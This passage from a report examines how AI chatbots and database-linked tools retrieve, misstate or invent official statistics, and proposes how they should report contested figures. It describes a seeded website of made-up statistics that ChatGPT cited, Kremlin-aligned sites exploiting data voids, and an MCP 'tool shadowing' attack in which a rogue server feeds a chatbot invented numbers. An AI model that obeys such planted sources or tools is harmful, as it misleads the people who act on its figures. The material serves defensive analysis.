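or 3.7%. That matches one of the two figures the summary gave for the last quarter. It had probably found growth compared with the same quarter a year earlier, while the question asked about growth from one quarter to the next. The correct ONS page was the first search result directly beneath the summary.

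Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta that the testers ran without web access, gave four different sets of figures in one session. This is what one would expect from a model that has learned roughly what growth rates look like but not these particular ones. Perplexity's answers are perhaps more dangerous, because the system did search the web and its figures look like an ordinary year of growth.

Claude, ChatGPT and a tool from the search engine DuckDuckGo each declined to answer at least once. Claude opened the correct ONS page but read the annual data instead of the quarterly data, then gave no figure. ChatGPT, asked again on another day, explained how to do the calculation but would not give a result. The inconsistency is a nuisance, though a refusal at least shows the user that there is a problem. All these products have changed since June 2025, and a single question about a year long before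 the web cannot show how often any of them fails.

### Web-searching systems in 2026

Later tests have used more questions. In early 2026, Tyagi, Blagg and Gutierrez of the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, assessed AI answers to 100 questions about data. They found critical errors in 17% of answers to general questions and 58% of answers about specific institutions. This gap resembles the one between Britain and Nigeria. AI systems are more likely to get a figure wrong when fewer documents repeat it. Whether an answer cited a source did not predict its accuracy. A citation alone is therefore no reason to trust a number, though it is still useful to someone who opens it, as the superseded ONS page shows.

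*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) tested whether chatbots' answers stay the same over time. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff scored the answers by hand. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But some chatbots gave outdated information as current, or missed that a policy or figure had changed. Others described the rules in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Chatbots could make the same error with statistics, since many British official figures cover only England, or England and Wales. The questions covered subjects such as voter identification and asylum support, so the results concern public information in general more than statistics.

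The most favourable evidence comes from an experiment designed to test forecasting. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four models with web search to predict sixteen American indicators every hour before their official release. The models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. As a check, the researchers let a model continue for five days after a release. Its answers quickly settled on the published value, which shows that a model with web search can find an official figure soon after it comes out.

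The conditions were about as easy as they could be. Zhao and colleagues specified the exact indicator, the unit and whether to compare with the previous month or the previous year, so the model did not have to interpret the question. The indicators included GDP and the unemployment rate, which hundreds of news sites report within minutes. Five days after a release, the figure has usually not yet been revised. The result is good evidence that retrieval can work for a prominent figure when the user defines it precisely. It does not show whether retrieval works for a vague request for "growth" or for a quarter with four successive published estimates.

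### The right database and the wrong series

A system that queries a database directly avoids old web pages, but it can still select the wrong series. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 to write programs that would answer 30 requests using Eurostat's database. One request was for the gap between women's and men's unemployment rates. Each request named the dataset, so the model did not have to find it. An answer counted as correct only if the program ran and the dataset, selection, format, values and unit were all right. The table shows the results of three runs, or 90 programs under each condition.

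| Help given to the model | Fully correct | Wrong, among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|
| The request only | 27.8% | 64.8% |
| Metadata on the dataset | 51.1% | 33.3% |
| Metadata, and up to three attempts with error messages | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| Metadata, and up to three attempts without error messages | 76.7% | 20.7% |

The last column matters most to users, because they will notice a program that crashes but may not notice one that runs and returns the wrong series. Without metadata, 39 of the 90 programs selected the wrong data, such as the wrong population group or measure. Only four did when the same model had a card listing the dataset's codes and their meanings, which a human analyst would have looked up.

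Extra attempts mainly helped when a program had failed to run. The experiment itself caused some of those failures. When the model had metadata but only one attempt, a safety filter blocked 15 programs because they used a common Python module. Retries helped much less when a program ran but gave a wrong answer, because the model got no feedback that the answer was wrong. Even under the best conditions, about one in five answers that a user would have received was incorrect, most often because of its format or unit. A change in an unemployment rate from 5% to 6%, for example, is one percentage point, not 1%.

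Scoring can make such systems look worse than they are. In an earlier run, Necula had not told the model exactly how to label rankings and units, so the evaluation rejected answers with correct figures. This lowered the score in the condition with error messages by 23.4 points. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026) has a similar problem. Given the correct tables, the models tested retrieved exactly the right observations for between 31% and 70% of questions, but no model got more than 16% of answers fully correct. Part of the difference came from correct answers in an unexpected format. A policy adviser would care much more about the observations than the format, so the higher percentages are more relevant, though 70% is still too low to rely on without checking.

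### When a source contradicts the model

None of these experiments shows what a model does when it meets two different figures. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, came closest. They tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, on questions with numerical answers, many of them from World Bank data, such as the number of pupils per teacher in Haiti in 1984. All of these models are now superseded. The experiment had three steps:

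1. The model gave its own answer.
2. The researchers told it that a named news outlet had given another answer, which was the true value multiplied by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3.
3. The model answered again.

The researchers measured how far a model's answer moved towards an outlet's claim. The answer should move further when the outlet is more reliable and when the claim is closer to the truth. Across nearly 670,000 trials, the models did little better than chance on either count. An outlet's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability, although both effects were small. Telling a model to rate the source's reliability before answering helped.

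This is relevant to official statistics because a web search often returns a producer's figure alongside copies on better-known sites. But the experiment tested the model's recall against a news outlet's claim, and there was one true value. When the World Bank gives two poverty rates for India, or the Gaza health ministry and a household survey give different death tolls, both figures come from serious sources and each may be right for its definition. The false claims in the experiment were also wrong by at least a factor of two, a much larger gap than in most official disputes.

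Another experiment suggests that the answer to a contested question can depend on the user's language. For *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026), Chupilkin asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate their agreement with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian), the average was −70 in Ukrainian and −45 in Russian. The statements were opinions, such as whether sanctions were justified, so the results do not show that the models would also give different death tolls in different languages. That possibility deserves testing, because an international organisation whose staff work in several languages could end up with several versions of the same briefing. Steinert and Kazenwadel examined it for ChatGPT in 2025, comparing its estimates of conflict deaths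 in Arabic with those in Hebrew, and its estimates in Turkish with those in Kurdish.

### Which failures better models have reduced

Tests from 2025 and 2026 use different questions and scoring, so comparing their results reveals little about progress. Comparing stronger and weaker models within one test is more informative. In Afolabi and colleagues' test, the three strongest models answered an average of 28% of the English questions about Nigeria correctly, against 15% for the other five. Their accuracy also varied less with the language of the question. But even the best models would answer most questions about Nigerian statistics incorrectly unless they could look up the figures.

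AI systems have probably improved more at looking up figures than at recalling them. The web-searching systems of June 2025 struggled with a single ONS series, while the models that Zhao and colleagues used easily found new American figures. But much of that difference may come from the questions, since a current unemployment rate is far easier to find than growth in 1973. Full Fact still found outdated answers in 2026.

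Ashkinaze and colleagues found that newer and larger models were better at moving towards true claims but no better at distinguishing reliable outlets from unreliable ones. Greater knowledge helps a model recognise an implausible number, but it helps much less when two numbers are both plausible, which is when the user most needs to know who produced each and how. GPT-5 was the newest model in that experiment, so later models may do better.

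### No test of rival official figures

All the tests that scored official figures compared each answer with a single correct value. The IMF used the latest edition of its own report, and the Market Research Society used the current ONS page. For the 54 African countries, Afolabi and colleagues chose one source for each indicator because surveys and databases disagree. That makes scoring consistent, but a model could lose marks for giving another official body's figure. Necula compared answers with a copy of Eurostat's data from 31 August 2026 and checked that no figure had changed since, which removed revisions from the experiment.

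These choices are reasonable for measuring accuracy, but a high score would not show that a system can handle a dispute over a figure. Suppose someone asks for the population of Papua New Guinea in 2021. One system replies "11.8 million". Another gives the same figure but adds that it is a model estimate and that the same statistical office counted only 10.2 million people in its 2024 census. The second answer is far more useful to a health ministry, but a test that checks only the number would score them equally.

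Some of the experiments also prevented models from giving the second kind of answer. Afolabi and colleagues told their models to answer without explanation or context, and counted refusals as errors. Crane and colleagues found that their early prompts produced many ranges and many failures to answer, so they instructed the model always to give a single number, which their calculations required. But a range or an admission of not knowing would often have been a better reply to someone about to act on the figure, and a test of contested statistics would have to give credit for it.

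## Invented figures and references in published and government documents

An AI system that searches the web can repeat an invented number and give a working link to its source. Metehan Yesilyurt tested this in 2026 by filling a new website with made-up statistics. He now works for Peec AI, which sells businesses tools for appearing in AI answers, so he has an interest in showing that businesses can get into those answers. However, he built the site in March, before joining the company in June.

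### A website of made-up statistics

In *Publish stats, get cited* (2026), Yesilyurt explains that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote about 50,000 pages for the site StateGlobe in one day, for about $30. He later added 15,000 list articles for another $20. The site claimed to cover marketing, online retail and web technology in 200 countries, but he did not check any of its numbers.

His earlier account, *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10* (Yesilyurt, 2026), gives a different size, model and cost. It reports 60,000 pages generated by the smaller GPT-4.1 nano for less than $10. By either account, a page cost less than a tenth of a cent. In the earlier account, a program combined 300 topics with 200 countries and asked the model for "2026 projections based on industry trends". Each page contained five key statistics, three paragraphs of analysis and two questions with answers. The model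 had no survey to draw on, so it generated plausible-sounding numbers.

Google listed nearly the whole site within a week, then almost stopped showing it after two search engine updates. ChatGPT kept opening the pages. The table separates what Yesilyurt measured from what he concluded.

| Measurement | Tool | What it shows | What he infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 72,000 page requests in 30 days | Cloudflare, which hosts the site | A program named ChatGPT-User asked for the pages | Each request answered a real person's question |
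| More than 10,000 visits since March | Google Analytics | Visitors arrived from ChatGPT | ChatGPT was still citing the site |
| Links from more than 330 other websites | Ahrefs and Semrush, which index links | Other sites, including Shopify and DHL, link to StateGlobe | AI answers helped to spread the numbers |

ChatGPT identifies itself as ChatGPT-User when it opens a page while writing an answer. But Search Engine Journal points out that any program can use that name, so a website owner has to check the sender's internet address against OpenAI's published list. Yesilyurt set up this check in March for his own visitor statistics. He does not say whether he applied it to the 72,000 requests, which he took from Cloudflare's data.

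Even if all 72,000 requests were genuine, they could have come from fewer questions. By Yesilyurt's description, ChatGPT turns each question into several searches and opens a handful of pages. It may also open a page without using it. Some of the questions may have come from software, since companies such as Peec AI track visibility by repeatedly sending chatbots the same prompts, and Yesilyurt set up this kind of tracking for StateGlobe.

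The visits are better evidence that ChatGPT showed people links to the site, because somebody normally has to click on a link to make a visit. They average roughly 50 a day, compared with about 2,400 requests a day in the latest month. If requests came at a similar rate throughout, there was about one visit for every 50 requests, so most people who received a StateGlobe number probably never looked at the page it came from.

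In a column, *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* (2026), Yesilyurt lists the documents that used his numbers: an investment research note from Qatar's largest financial group, an academic article, an Indian business publication and a report by a Canadian community of influencers. Cornelißen notes in *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* (2026) that Yesilyurt does not precisely identify the academic article or the research note. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check how their writers used the numbers, and they cannot check whether the writers found them through ChatGPT. Google was also showing the site in its first weeks, so some may have found it there.

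Yesilyurt put a notice about the experiment on the site's homepage but encoded it so that web crawlers could not read it. ChatGPT therefore had less warning than human visitors, although a person who followed a link straight to a statistics page could also have missed the notice.

### Why a chatbot would choose such a page

*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers invented a concept and posted about it on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, but the researchers' attempts with most other topics failed.

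A shortage of competing pages may explain part of StateGlobe's success. Hardly anyone publishes figures on how companies in a particular country divide their search-engine marketing budgets, so a page with exactly that title has little competition. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) calls such gaps data voids. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (GDI, 2026) reports a test that GDI commissioned of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Both models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven in ten of the answers assessed. The test sought out subjects where the models were likely to fail, so the rate is a poor guide to how they answer ordinary questions.

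StateGlobe's topics were commercial, and its success does not show that a chatbot would accept an invented figure for US GDP, which thousands of pages report correctly. Chatbots are more likely to accept invented figures for less documented official statistics, such as those on health in Nigeria, because an invented rate stated in a plain sentence on a web page could be easier to find than the real one.

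### From a web page to a respectable source

Suppose an invented page states that 37% of small firms in Kenya sell online. The number could then pass through these steps:

1. A chatbot answers "about 37%" and links to the page.
2. An analyst at a bank copies the number into a report and cites the website.
3. A ministry's briefing takes the number from the report and cites the bank.
4. A chatbot finds the report and the briefing, and gives 37% with two links.

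By the third step, the number is attributed to a bank and the website is no longer named. By the fourth, a user sees two reputable sources that agree, although both got the number from the same page. This circular citation can also happen without AI. In 2024, two UN agencies cited each other for the number of women killed in Gaza. Yesilyurt calls the process citation laundering and writes that "every citation made it look more trustworthy".

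The first two steps are the hardest to document because a chatbot's answer usually reaches one person in a private conversation, while a newspaper's error stays in print. A Lawfare article on propaganda calls the repetition of false claims in chatbot answers essentially untraceable for this reason. An investigator who finds an invented number in a bank's report can see which website the report cites but not whether a chatbot supplied the number.

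A report by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG shows how a false claim can get back into AI answers. KPMG withdrew the report, on companies' use of AI agents, in June 2026 after the Swiss bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said that its claims about them were untrue, according to Constantin (2026) in *KPMG pulled its AI report*. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, checked the report's 45 references. InternetUA's *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026) gives the results:

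| Result of the check | References |
|---|---|
| Pointed to a real source | 5 |
| Used a real organisation or article, with an altered title and invented details | 28 |
| Too vague for anyone to establish whether the source existed | 12 |

GPTZero, which has a commercial interest in that conclusion, blamed AI for the errors. The denials don't depend on GPTZero, though, since UBS knows whether it uses AI agents to give investment advice. According to InternetUA, some of the report's false claims had already reached ChatGPT and Gemini by the time KPMG removed it. Someone checking the claim about UBS with a chatbot could therefore have seen it confirmed, with KPMG as the source.

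### Invented references in government documents

In June 2026, Scroll.in surveyed five cases in which AI-generated text or references had embarrassed governments. One was South Africa's draft national policy on AI, published that April. Article One, a civil rights group, said in a letter that AI had invented at least six of the 67 sources in the draft's bibliography, and the news site News24 reported that several of the journals did not exist. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft within the month. He admitted that his department had not spotted the invented references before asking for public comment, according to Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026). The Next Web reported that the government gave no date for a new version.

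A quick spot check could easily have missed the problem. If six of 67 references are false and a reviewer looks up five at random, the chance of finding none of the false ones is

(61 × 60 × 59 × 58 × 57) ÷ (67 × 66 × 65 × 64 × 63) ≈ 0.62

or 62%. Looking up twenty would still leave a chance of about 11%. A department that wants to be sure has to look up every reference, which for 67 of them is perhaps a day or two of work.

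In the United States, suspect references helped to stop a policy in court. The Department of Health and Human Services had changed the conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. HealthDay (2026) reported that two county governments and several health care and education groups sued in July 2026. On 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) barred the department from applying the new policy until he rules on the case. The department had cited seven articles. According to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies*, two appeared to be entirely made up and three others were not in the journals the department named. Checking any three of the seven would have revealed at least one faulty reference.

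Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", which expresses a suspicion about their origin but does not prove it. According to Common Dreams, he also cited unrebutted evidence that abstinence-only programmes generally do not reduce teenage pregnancy. He did not restore about $67 million in grants that the department had already cancelled. Scroll.in's survey also includes the department's earlier report on children's health, from May 2025, because it listed studies that do not exist.

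International organisations that produce official statistics have the same problem. In March 2025 the World Bank published a report on obesity in South Asia that contained at least 14 references to works that do not exist. Three of the report's four authors worked for the World Bank. The World Bank took the report off its website for review after a journalist's inquiry, according to Retraction Watch's *World Bank report ‘removed for review’ of nonexistent references*. Nobody has shown that AI wrote the references, and the case casts no doubt on the World Bank's poverty rates, which are separate work. But it shows that an analyst cannot assume everything an organisation publishes is equally well checked.

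Deloitte, another large consulting firm, sold a Canadian province a report on its shortage of nurses and doctors. Paoli (2025) reported in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* that the document cited several invented studies and credited them to real researchers. Readers who recognised the names would have had more reason to trust the references.

The known inventions in these government documents are all references. None is a made-up population or growth rate, possibly because false references are easier to expose. Anyone can search a journal and find that an article is missing, but a false percentage looks like any other. When a false reference supports a number, readers can't find out who produced the number, what it measures or which year it covers.

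### Why a link is not enough

Checking that a link works catches only the crudest problem in the table, because a link shows where a number appears but not whether anyone measured it.

| Problem | Does the source exist? | Does it contain the number or claim? | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reference, as in South Africa's draft policy | No | No | Search the journal or publisher's own site |
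| Real source that does not support the claim | Yes | No | Read it |
| Invented number on a real page, as on StateGlobe | Yes | Yes | Look for the producer and its method |
| Two sources with one origin, as with the two UN agencies | Yes | Yes | Follow both citations back |

The usual check, opening the link and finding the number, would not expose StateGlobe, but asking who had collected the data would. The site neither produced the data nor relayed it from another source, because nobody had measured anything. The scale was another clue. Interviewing only 500 companies in each of 200 countries would take 100,000 interviews, and an organisation that had done so would normally describe its sample, if only to advertise the work.

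Tracing KPMG's claims would have meant asking UBS or reading what the bank had published about its own systems, and tracing the grant conditions would have meant opening seven articles. Neither takes long compared with writing the document, although someone with twenty minutes to prepare a minister's briefing may have time to trace only the two or three numbers on which the decision depends.

Tracing a figure can also lead to an untrustworthy producer. A paper mill is a business that sells authorship of low-quality or fabricated research articles. According to Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026), an analysis of nearly 2,000 articles linked to one suspected mill found that clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite them. These articles exist, with named authors and a description of methods. An analyst who traces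 a number to one of them still has to judge whether the study took place as described, for instance by checking whether the data are available and whether independent researchers have obtained a similar result.

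## AI systems that query official databases

An AI system that takes its figures directly from a producer's database will not pick up an invented statistic from a site like StateGlobe. The IMF built StatGPT on this principle, and US federal agencies have begun connecting chatbots to their data in a similar way.

### How StatGPT answers a question

StatGPT uses a language model to write a query and an official database to supply the number, which Tebrake describes as the "big idea" behind it. Suppose a user asks how unemployment in the United States has changed since 2020. StatGPT works through these steps:

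1. It tidies up the question and picks out the country (the United States) and the period (2020 onwards).
2. It searches the available indicators by keyword and by meaning, so that "jobless" can lead to "unemployment rate".
3. It selects a dataset that contains the indicator.
4. It checks whether the dataset has figures for that country and period.
5. It sends the query to the database and displays the values that come back.

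StatGPT can misinterpret the user's request in any of the first three steps. The last step is an ordinary database lookup, which gives the same value every time until the producer changes it. Other components list the available datasets and answer general questions. Hurree Gobin's slides also show a companion tool, Talk to the Manuals, which answers questions about definitions from the international standards for macroeconomic statistics.

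One program can query many agencies because they share a standard, SDMX (Statistical Data and Metadata Exchange). SDMX identifies each figure by several dimensions, such as country, indicator and time. Each dimension has a list of permitted codes, and a separate file specifies each dataset's dimensions. According to API Evangelist, the IMF's interface lets programs look up the code lists before they request any data. Teal Insights, which publishes software for querying IMF data, gives an example request for the countries "USA" and "CAN" in the dataset "FM" (the IMF's *Fiscal Monitor*). The request names no indicator, so it covers all the indicators in the dataset. A user who wants only government debt has to add an indicator code, and gross and net debt have different codes.

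### Who has tested StatGPT

The IMF developed StatGPT with the software company EPAM. They first showed it in October 2023 and launched version 2.0 in November 2024, according to BigDATAwire's *EPAM Unveils StatGPT 2.0 Platform with IMF, Enhancing Global Data Accessibility*. Ecosyste.ms' *StatGPT Backend* shows that the underlying code was public under an open licence by April 2026.

EPAM reported that more than 100 people from national statistical offices and the organisations that sponsor SDMX had evaluated StatGPT 2.0 on eight datasets. These testers know statistical terms well, so they probably phrase their questions more precisely than a minister's adviser would. Nobody seems to have published an independent measurement of how often StatGPT chooses the right series. EPAM's *Market Research Society Report* uses the British test of chatbots on GDP in 1973 to promote StatGPT, but gives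 no result for StatGPT.

Tebrake and colleagues promise exact figures, but a system can deliver them only if its query is correct. The model in Necula's Eurostat experiment sometimes selected the wrong data. StatGPT may do better because it fills in a fixed query template instead of writing a new program each time.

### The Model Context Protocol

StatGPT is a single application, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, allows any compatible chatbot to use outside tools. The organisation that owns a database can set up an MCP server, a program that gives chatbots a list of tools with a description of each.

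*Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data* (Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues) explains the process with a question about how many adults in Worcester County, Massachusetts, went to the dentist in 2018. The chatbot reads the descriptions of its tools and finds one that fetches local health data. It fills in the year (2018), the measure ("DENTIST") and the type of area (county). The server turns these into a database query and passes the result back to the chatbot. Because the chatbot writes the answer, it can still describe a correct number wrongly.

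The US Census Bureau and the Government Publishing Office (GPO) have both released public MCP servers, according to Paubox's *Feds adopt open-source protocol to connect AI chatbots with public data*. The GPO server, which the agency's *AI Agents Meet Federal Data* announced as a preview, provides government documents, not statistics. Speakers at a webinar said that such servers still needed evaluation, including of their accuracy and how people use them, according to NISS's summary, *Empowering Generative AI with Trusted Federal Data*.

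*Challenges and Insights in Developing and Evaluating a Retrieval Augmented Generation Agent* (2025) describes a different approach, an experimental assistant from France's statistical office, INSEE, that searches the office's own website. The model still has to read the number correctly from a page it retrieves, but that page may also explain what the number means.

Mendoza and colleagues found several unofficial servers for census data and warned that they could contain errors or omit important context. They also describe an attack called tool shadowing, in which someone sets up a server whose tools have the same names as genuine ones. A chatbot connected to that server could make no retrieval error and still return an invented figure. Mendoza and colleagues propose an official register of government servers, possibly on Data.gov, the federal data catalogue.

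### The American pilot

Mendoza and colleagues carried out their pilot in July and August 2025 as fellows of the U.S. Digital Corps, a government programme for early-career technologists. FedScoop reported that initial accuracy was 0% on one database and 2.1% on another, and that MCP raised it to 95%. All three figures are in the original report, but the low ones and the high one come from different models and partly different questions.

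The researchers used two databases. PLACES, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), contains health estimates for counties, towns and neighbourhoods. USAspending covers federal contracts, grants and loans. Typical questions were what percentage of people in Wayne County, Michigan, experienced food insecurity in 2022, and how much the health department awarded to non-profit organisations in Texas that year.

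The researchers first asked the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini each question ten times, without a server. Both could usually explain how the CDC produced its estimates, but they almost never gave the right number. When asked to look up a PLACES figure, ChatGPT was wrong in 73% of attempts, while Gemini declined to answer in 63%. In a second round, the researchers pasted the database's response into the question, and ChatGPT, which no longer had to find the data itself, answered correctly nearly every time.

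In the third round they built a server for each database and tested Claude Sonnet 4 with and without them. The servers raised its accuracy from 18% to 95%, which is a fairer comparison than the one in the press. The 95% is an average of the results for the two databases:

(100% for PLACES + 89.5% for USAspending) ÷ 2 ≈ 95%

Claude answered 17 of the 19 USAspending questions fully correctly. Seven of the 19 were about definitions and methods, which ChatGPT and Gemini had answered perfectly without a server. Of the 12 that required data, Claude got 10 or 11 right (83% or 92%). One of its two failures happened because part of the database was offline.

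The researchers excluded three more questions from the 95% score because their server did not cover the necessary parts of the database. One asked how much the Department of Education had committed in direct payments to individuals in 2020. If Claude got all three wrong, including them would lower its USAspending score to 17 out of 22, or 77%. On these questions, Claude with a server sometimes used an unsuitable tool and gave a wrong figure where models without a server had declined to answer.

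The pilot is good evidence that a server helps a chatbot find a figure in a known database. It is weaker evidence about contested figures, because Claude never had to choose a producer. Every question in the third round named the database, as in "According to the CDC PLACES dataset".

The researchers' own answer key contains a mistake about indicators. It names Putnam County, with 14,934, as the Florida county with the most adults with depression. But it also lists 193,043 adults with asthma in Miami-Dade County, or 9.0%, which implies about 2.1 million adults there. Even 1% of them would be about 21,000 people. The writer of the key apparently looked up the county with the highest rate of depression instead of the largest number of cases. The question was only in the first round, so the mistake does not affect the 95%.

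People also misreported the result. The fellows' own announcement, *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data* (2026), says that accuracy improved "by 95%" instead of to 95%. A 95% improvement on 18% would be only about 35%. Paubox wrote that ChatGPT and Gemini had achieved the 95%, although the researchers tested neither with a server.

### What a database has to supply

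A program can choose the right value only if the database describes its values in a form that the program can read. The table lists the main items in such a description and what can happen without them.

| Metadata | Example | Possible mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | In West Lafayette, Indiana, 26.5% of adults lacked social support in 2022, or 22.3% after adjusting for age | Comparing towns without allowing for their different age structures |
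| Reference period | The 2024 release of PLACES contains data from 2022 | Using the 2022 release for a question about 2022 |
| Vintage | The IMF put Canada's growth in 2024 at 1.6% in October 2025 and 2.0% in April 2026 | Treating a revision as a change in the economy |
| Unit | BEA's quarterly growth rates are annualised | Reading 4% as growth within three months |
| Status | A code marks a value as provisional, estimated or forecast | Presenting a projection as a measurement |
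| Series break | India's GDP moved to a new base year in 2026 | Calculating growth from two different series |

ChatGPT and Gemini often made the mistake in the second row. Mendoza and colleagues explain that a warning about the delay was hard to find because it appeared on a third-party website, for one release only, and was missing from the CDC's own methods pages.

Such problems are common because producers often write metadata for human readers. Choi, Kipkeeva and colleagues (2024) note in *Generative AI and official statistics* that it is frequently unstructured text, which is hard to standardise. The research organisation NORC is building a tool to evaluate how well AI systems understand federal statistics. It has found so far that they frequently miss footnotes, release notes and revision documents unless the user explicitly asks about them (America's DataHub, *Measuring Large Language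 Model Understanding of Federal Statistical Data*). Storing this information with each value would help, as would the machine-readable update times that USAFacts' *AI-ready data* recommends. FCSM, a committee of American federal statisticians, set a similar goal in *AI-Ready Federal Statistical Data*.

Some of what experts know about data can't be recorded as a code. In the PLACES data, the share of adults without health insurance in Nassau, New York, fell from 11.7% in 2020 to 6.2% in 2021. An experienced analyst would ask whether the survey or the model had changed before reporting that the share had nearly halved. The unpublished draft *Implications for Federal Statistical Agencies* describes how an MCP server can supply this kind of advice along with census data. Three AI models rated the resulting answers better on all five of the draft's quality measures. This is encouraging but weak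 evidence, since AI judges may simply give higher scores to answers with more caveats.

### One question with two correct answers

Even perfect metadata does not show what the user meant. Suppose an adviser asks at the end of August 2026 how fast the American economy grew in the second quarter. BEA and the OECD both publish the figure and run databases that accept structured queries.

| | BEA | OECD |
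|---|---|---|
| Growth | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Indicator | Real GDP growth, annualised | Real GDP growth over a year |
| Compared with | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2025 |
| Vintage | August 2026 | August 2026 |
| Role | Producer of the American accounts | Relies on the American accounts |

Both answers are correct, and they are consistent with each other. Growth over a year combines the four latest annualised quarterly rates, *a*₁ to *a*₄:

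growth over a year = [(1 + *a*₁)(1 + *a*₂)(1 + *a*₃)(1 + *a*₄)]^(1/4) − 1

The OECD's figure of 2.1% is growth over the past year, which is close to the average of BEA's annualized rates for the four quarters. BEA's rates for the first two quarters of 2026 were 2.1% and 1.5%, which implies that the previous two quarters averaged about 2.4%. An adviser who wants to know whether the economy is slowing needs the BEA figure. The OECD figure is better for growth over the past year.

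In September, BEA revised its rate to 2.2%. A system that compared this with the OECD's August figure could report that the two official figures nearly matched, even though they measure different things.

Data Stewards' *StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data* warns that a system may equate a general word such as "inflation" with whichever indicator is easiest to find. One safeguard is to show the user what the system chose. The *GTDC Portal Guide*, an EPAM manual for a data portal, describes a screen that shows a query's country, indicator and period, which the user can change, and the date the dataset was last updated. The screen helps users who know that several indicators exist, but others may see "GDP growth" and accept it. The portal lets users download the figures without their metadata, so the next reader may be unable to check which indicator was used.

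### Figures that a query will not find

Some systems find only the latest vintage unless the user asks for an older one. An unofficial server for IMF data, cyanheads' *imf-mcp-server*, omits past editions such as the October 2025 *World Economic Outlook* from its list of datasets by default. As with FRED, anyone reconstructing what officials knew at the time has to change the setting, and a chatbot may not account for this.

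Sometimes the producer has collected the data but never published the exact figure, such as the income of a particular group of workers in one state. An AI system can then try to calculate it from individual survey records. Dotter and Shao (2026) tested this in *Trusting your LLM* with 35 questions about the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey. Models that could write and run code on the records were much more accurate than models that had to reason without them, though results varied between models. A figure calculated this way is a new estimate, so the AI system should not present it as one the Census Bureau published.

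Independent estimates are harder to find, because they may not be in any official database. A query to the World Bank's database for Papua New Guinea's population will not return the WorldPop estimate. A system that took its figures for Gaza only from the health ministry would report the ministry's count exactly but miss the household survey. It would have to search published research to find the survey, with the usual risks of retrieval.

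Tebrake and colleagues hope eventually to build a Global Trusted Data Commons, a comprehensive index of official statistics for AI systems. The index could make it much easier to see that BEA and the OECD publish different growth rates. But if it includes only official statistics, it will leave out the Gaza survey too.

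## What an AI tool should report with a contested figure

A tool that searches both official databases and published research can find several figures for the same quantity, and must then decide what to tell the user about them. Each of the nine requirements in the table responds to a failure that researchers, journalists or officials have documented. The requirements are proposals, and nobody seems to have tested them together, so the last column gives the evidence on each one separately.

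| Proposed requirement | Failure behind it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| State the indicator | A Google search summary apparently gave growth over a year to someone who had asked about quarterly growth | Metadata helped a model select the right Eurostat series; no test of the effect on users |
| Name the producer, and any relayer | Two UN agencies cited each other for the number of women killed in Gaza | No test |
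| Give the reference period and vintage | ChatGPT took British growth in 1973 from a superseded page | No test |
| Say whether the figure is a count, an estimate or a projection | Many people repeated a projection of 186,000 deaths in Gaza as the toll so far | The word "estimated" alone did not make readers more aware of uncertainty |
| Give the interval, and say what it leaves out | The interval for Papua New Guinea's modelled population ignored the uncertainty about buildings hidden by trees | Ranges hardly reduced the public's trust |
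| Never join figures across a series break | Critics calculated Indian growth of 2.6% from totals on two base years | No test |
| State the base of every percentage | A press release called an estimate "41% higher" than a count that was 41% lower | No test |
| Say who disputes the figure, and on what evidence | A query to the World Bank's database for Papua New Guinea's population does not return the higher WorldPop estimate | No test |
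| Decline to give a number that the tool cannot trace | Llama 3.1, without web access, gave four different sets of growth rates in one session | Some chatbots already decline, but inconsistently |

To trace a figure, the tool has to open the producer's table, report or database while it answers and find the value there. Recalling a source from memory is not enough. If the tool finds only a copy published by someone else, it can give the number and say whose copy it used. If it finds neither, it should name the body most likely to publish the figure, which helps the user more than a refusal. When the tool calculates a figure itself, such as GDP per head, it should show the inputs and the calculation.

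Users sometimes ask for invented figures. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, permits a model to make up official statistics for a satirical article. OpenAI's example attributes an unemployment rate of 2.3% to a "Ministry of Finance". The user knows the rate is fictional, but someone who later finds the sentence on a website may not. A model could reduce that risk by giving the ministry an obviously fictional name.

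Most answers need only some of the nine items. The tool should give the indicator, producer and reference period with every figure. It needs to give the base only when it compares two numbers as a percentage, and to mention a series break only when it compares two periods. Deciding whether to mention a dispute is harder, because almost every official figure has critics.

### When to show a rival figure

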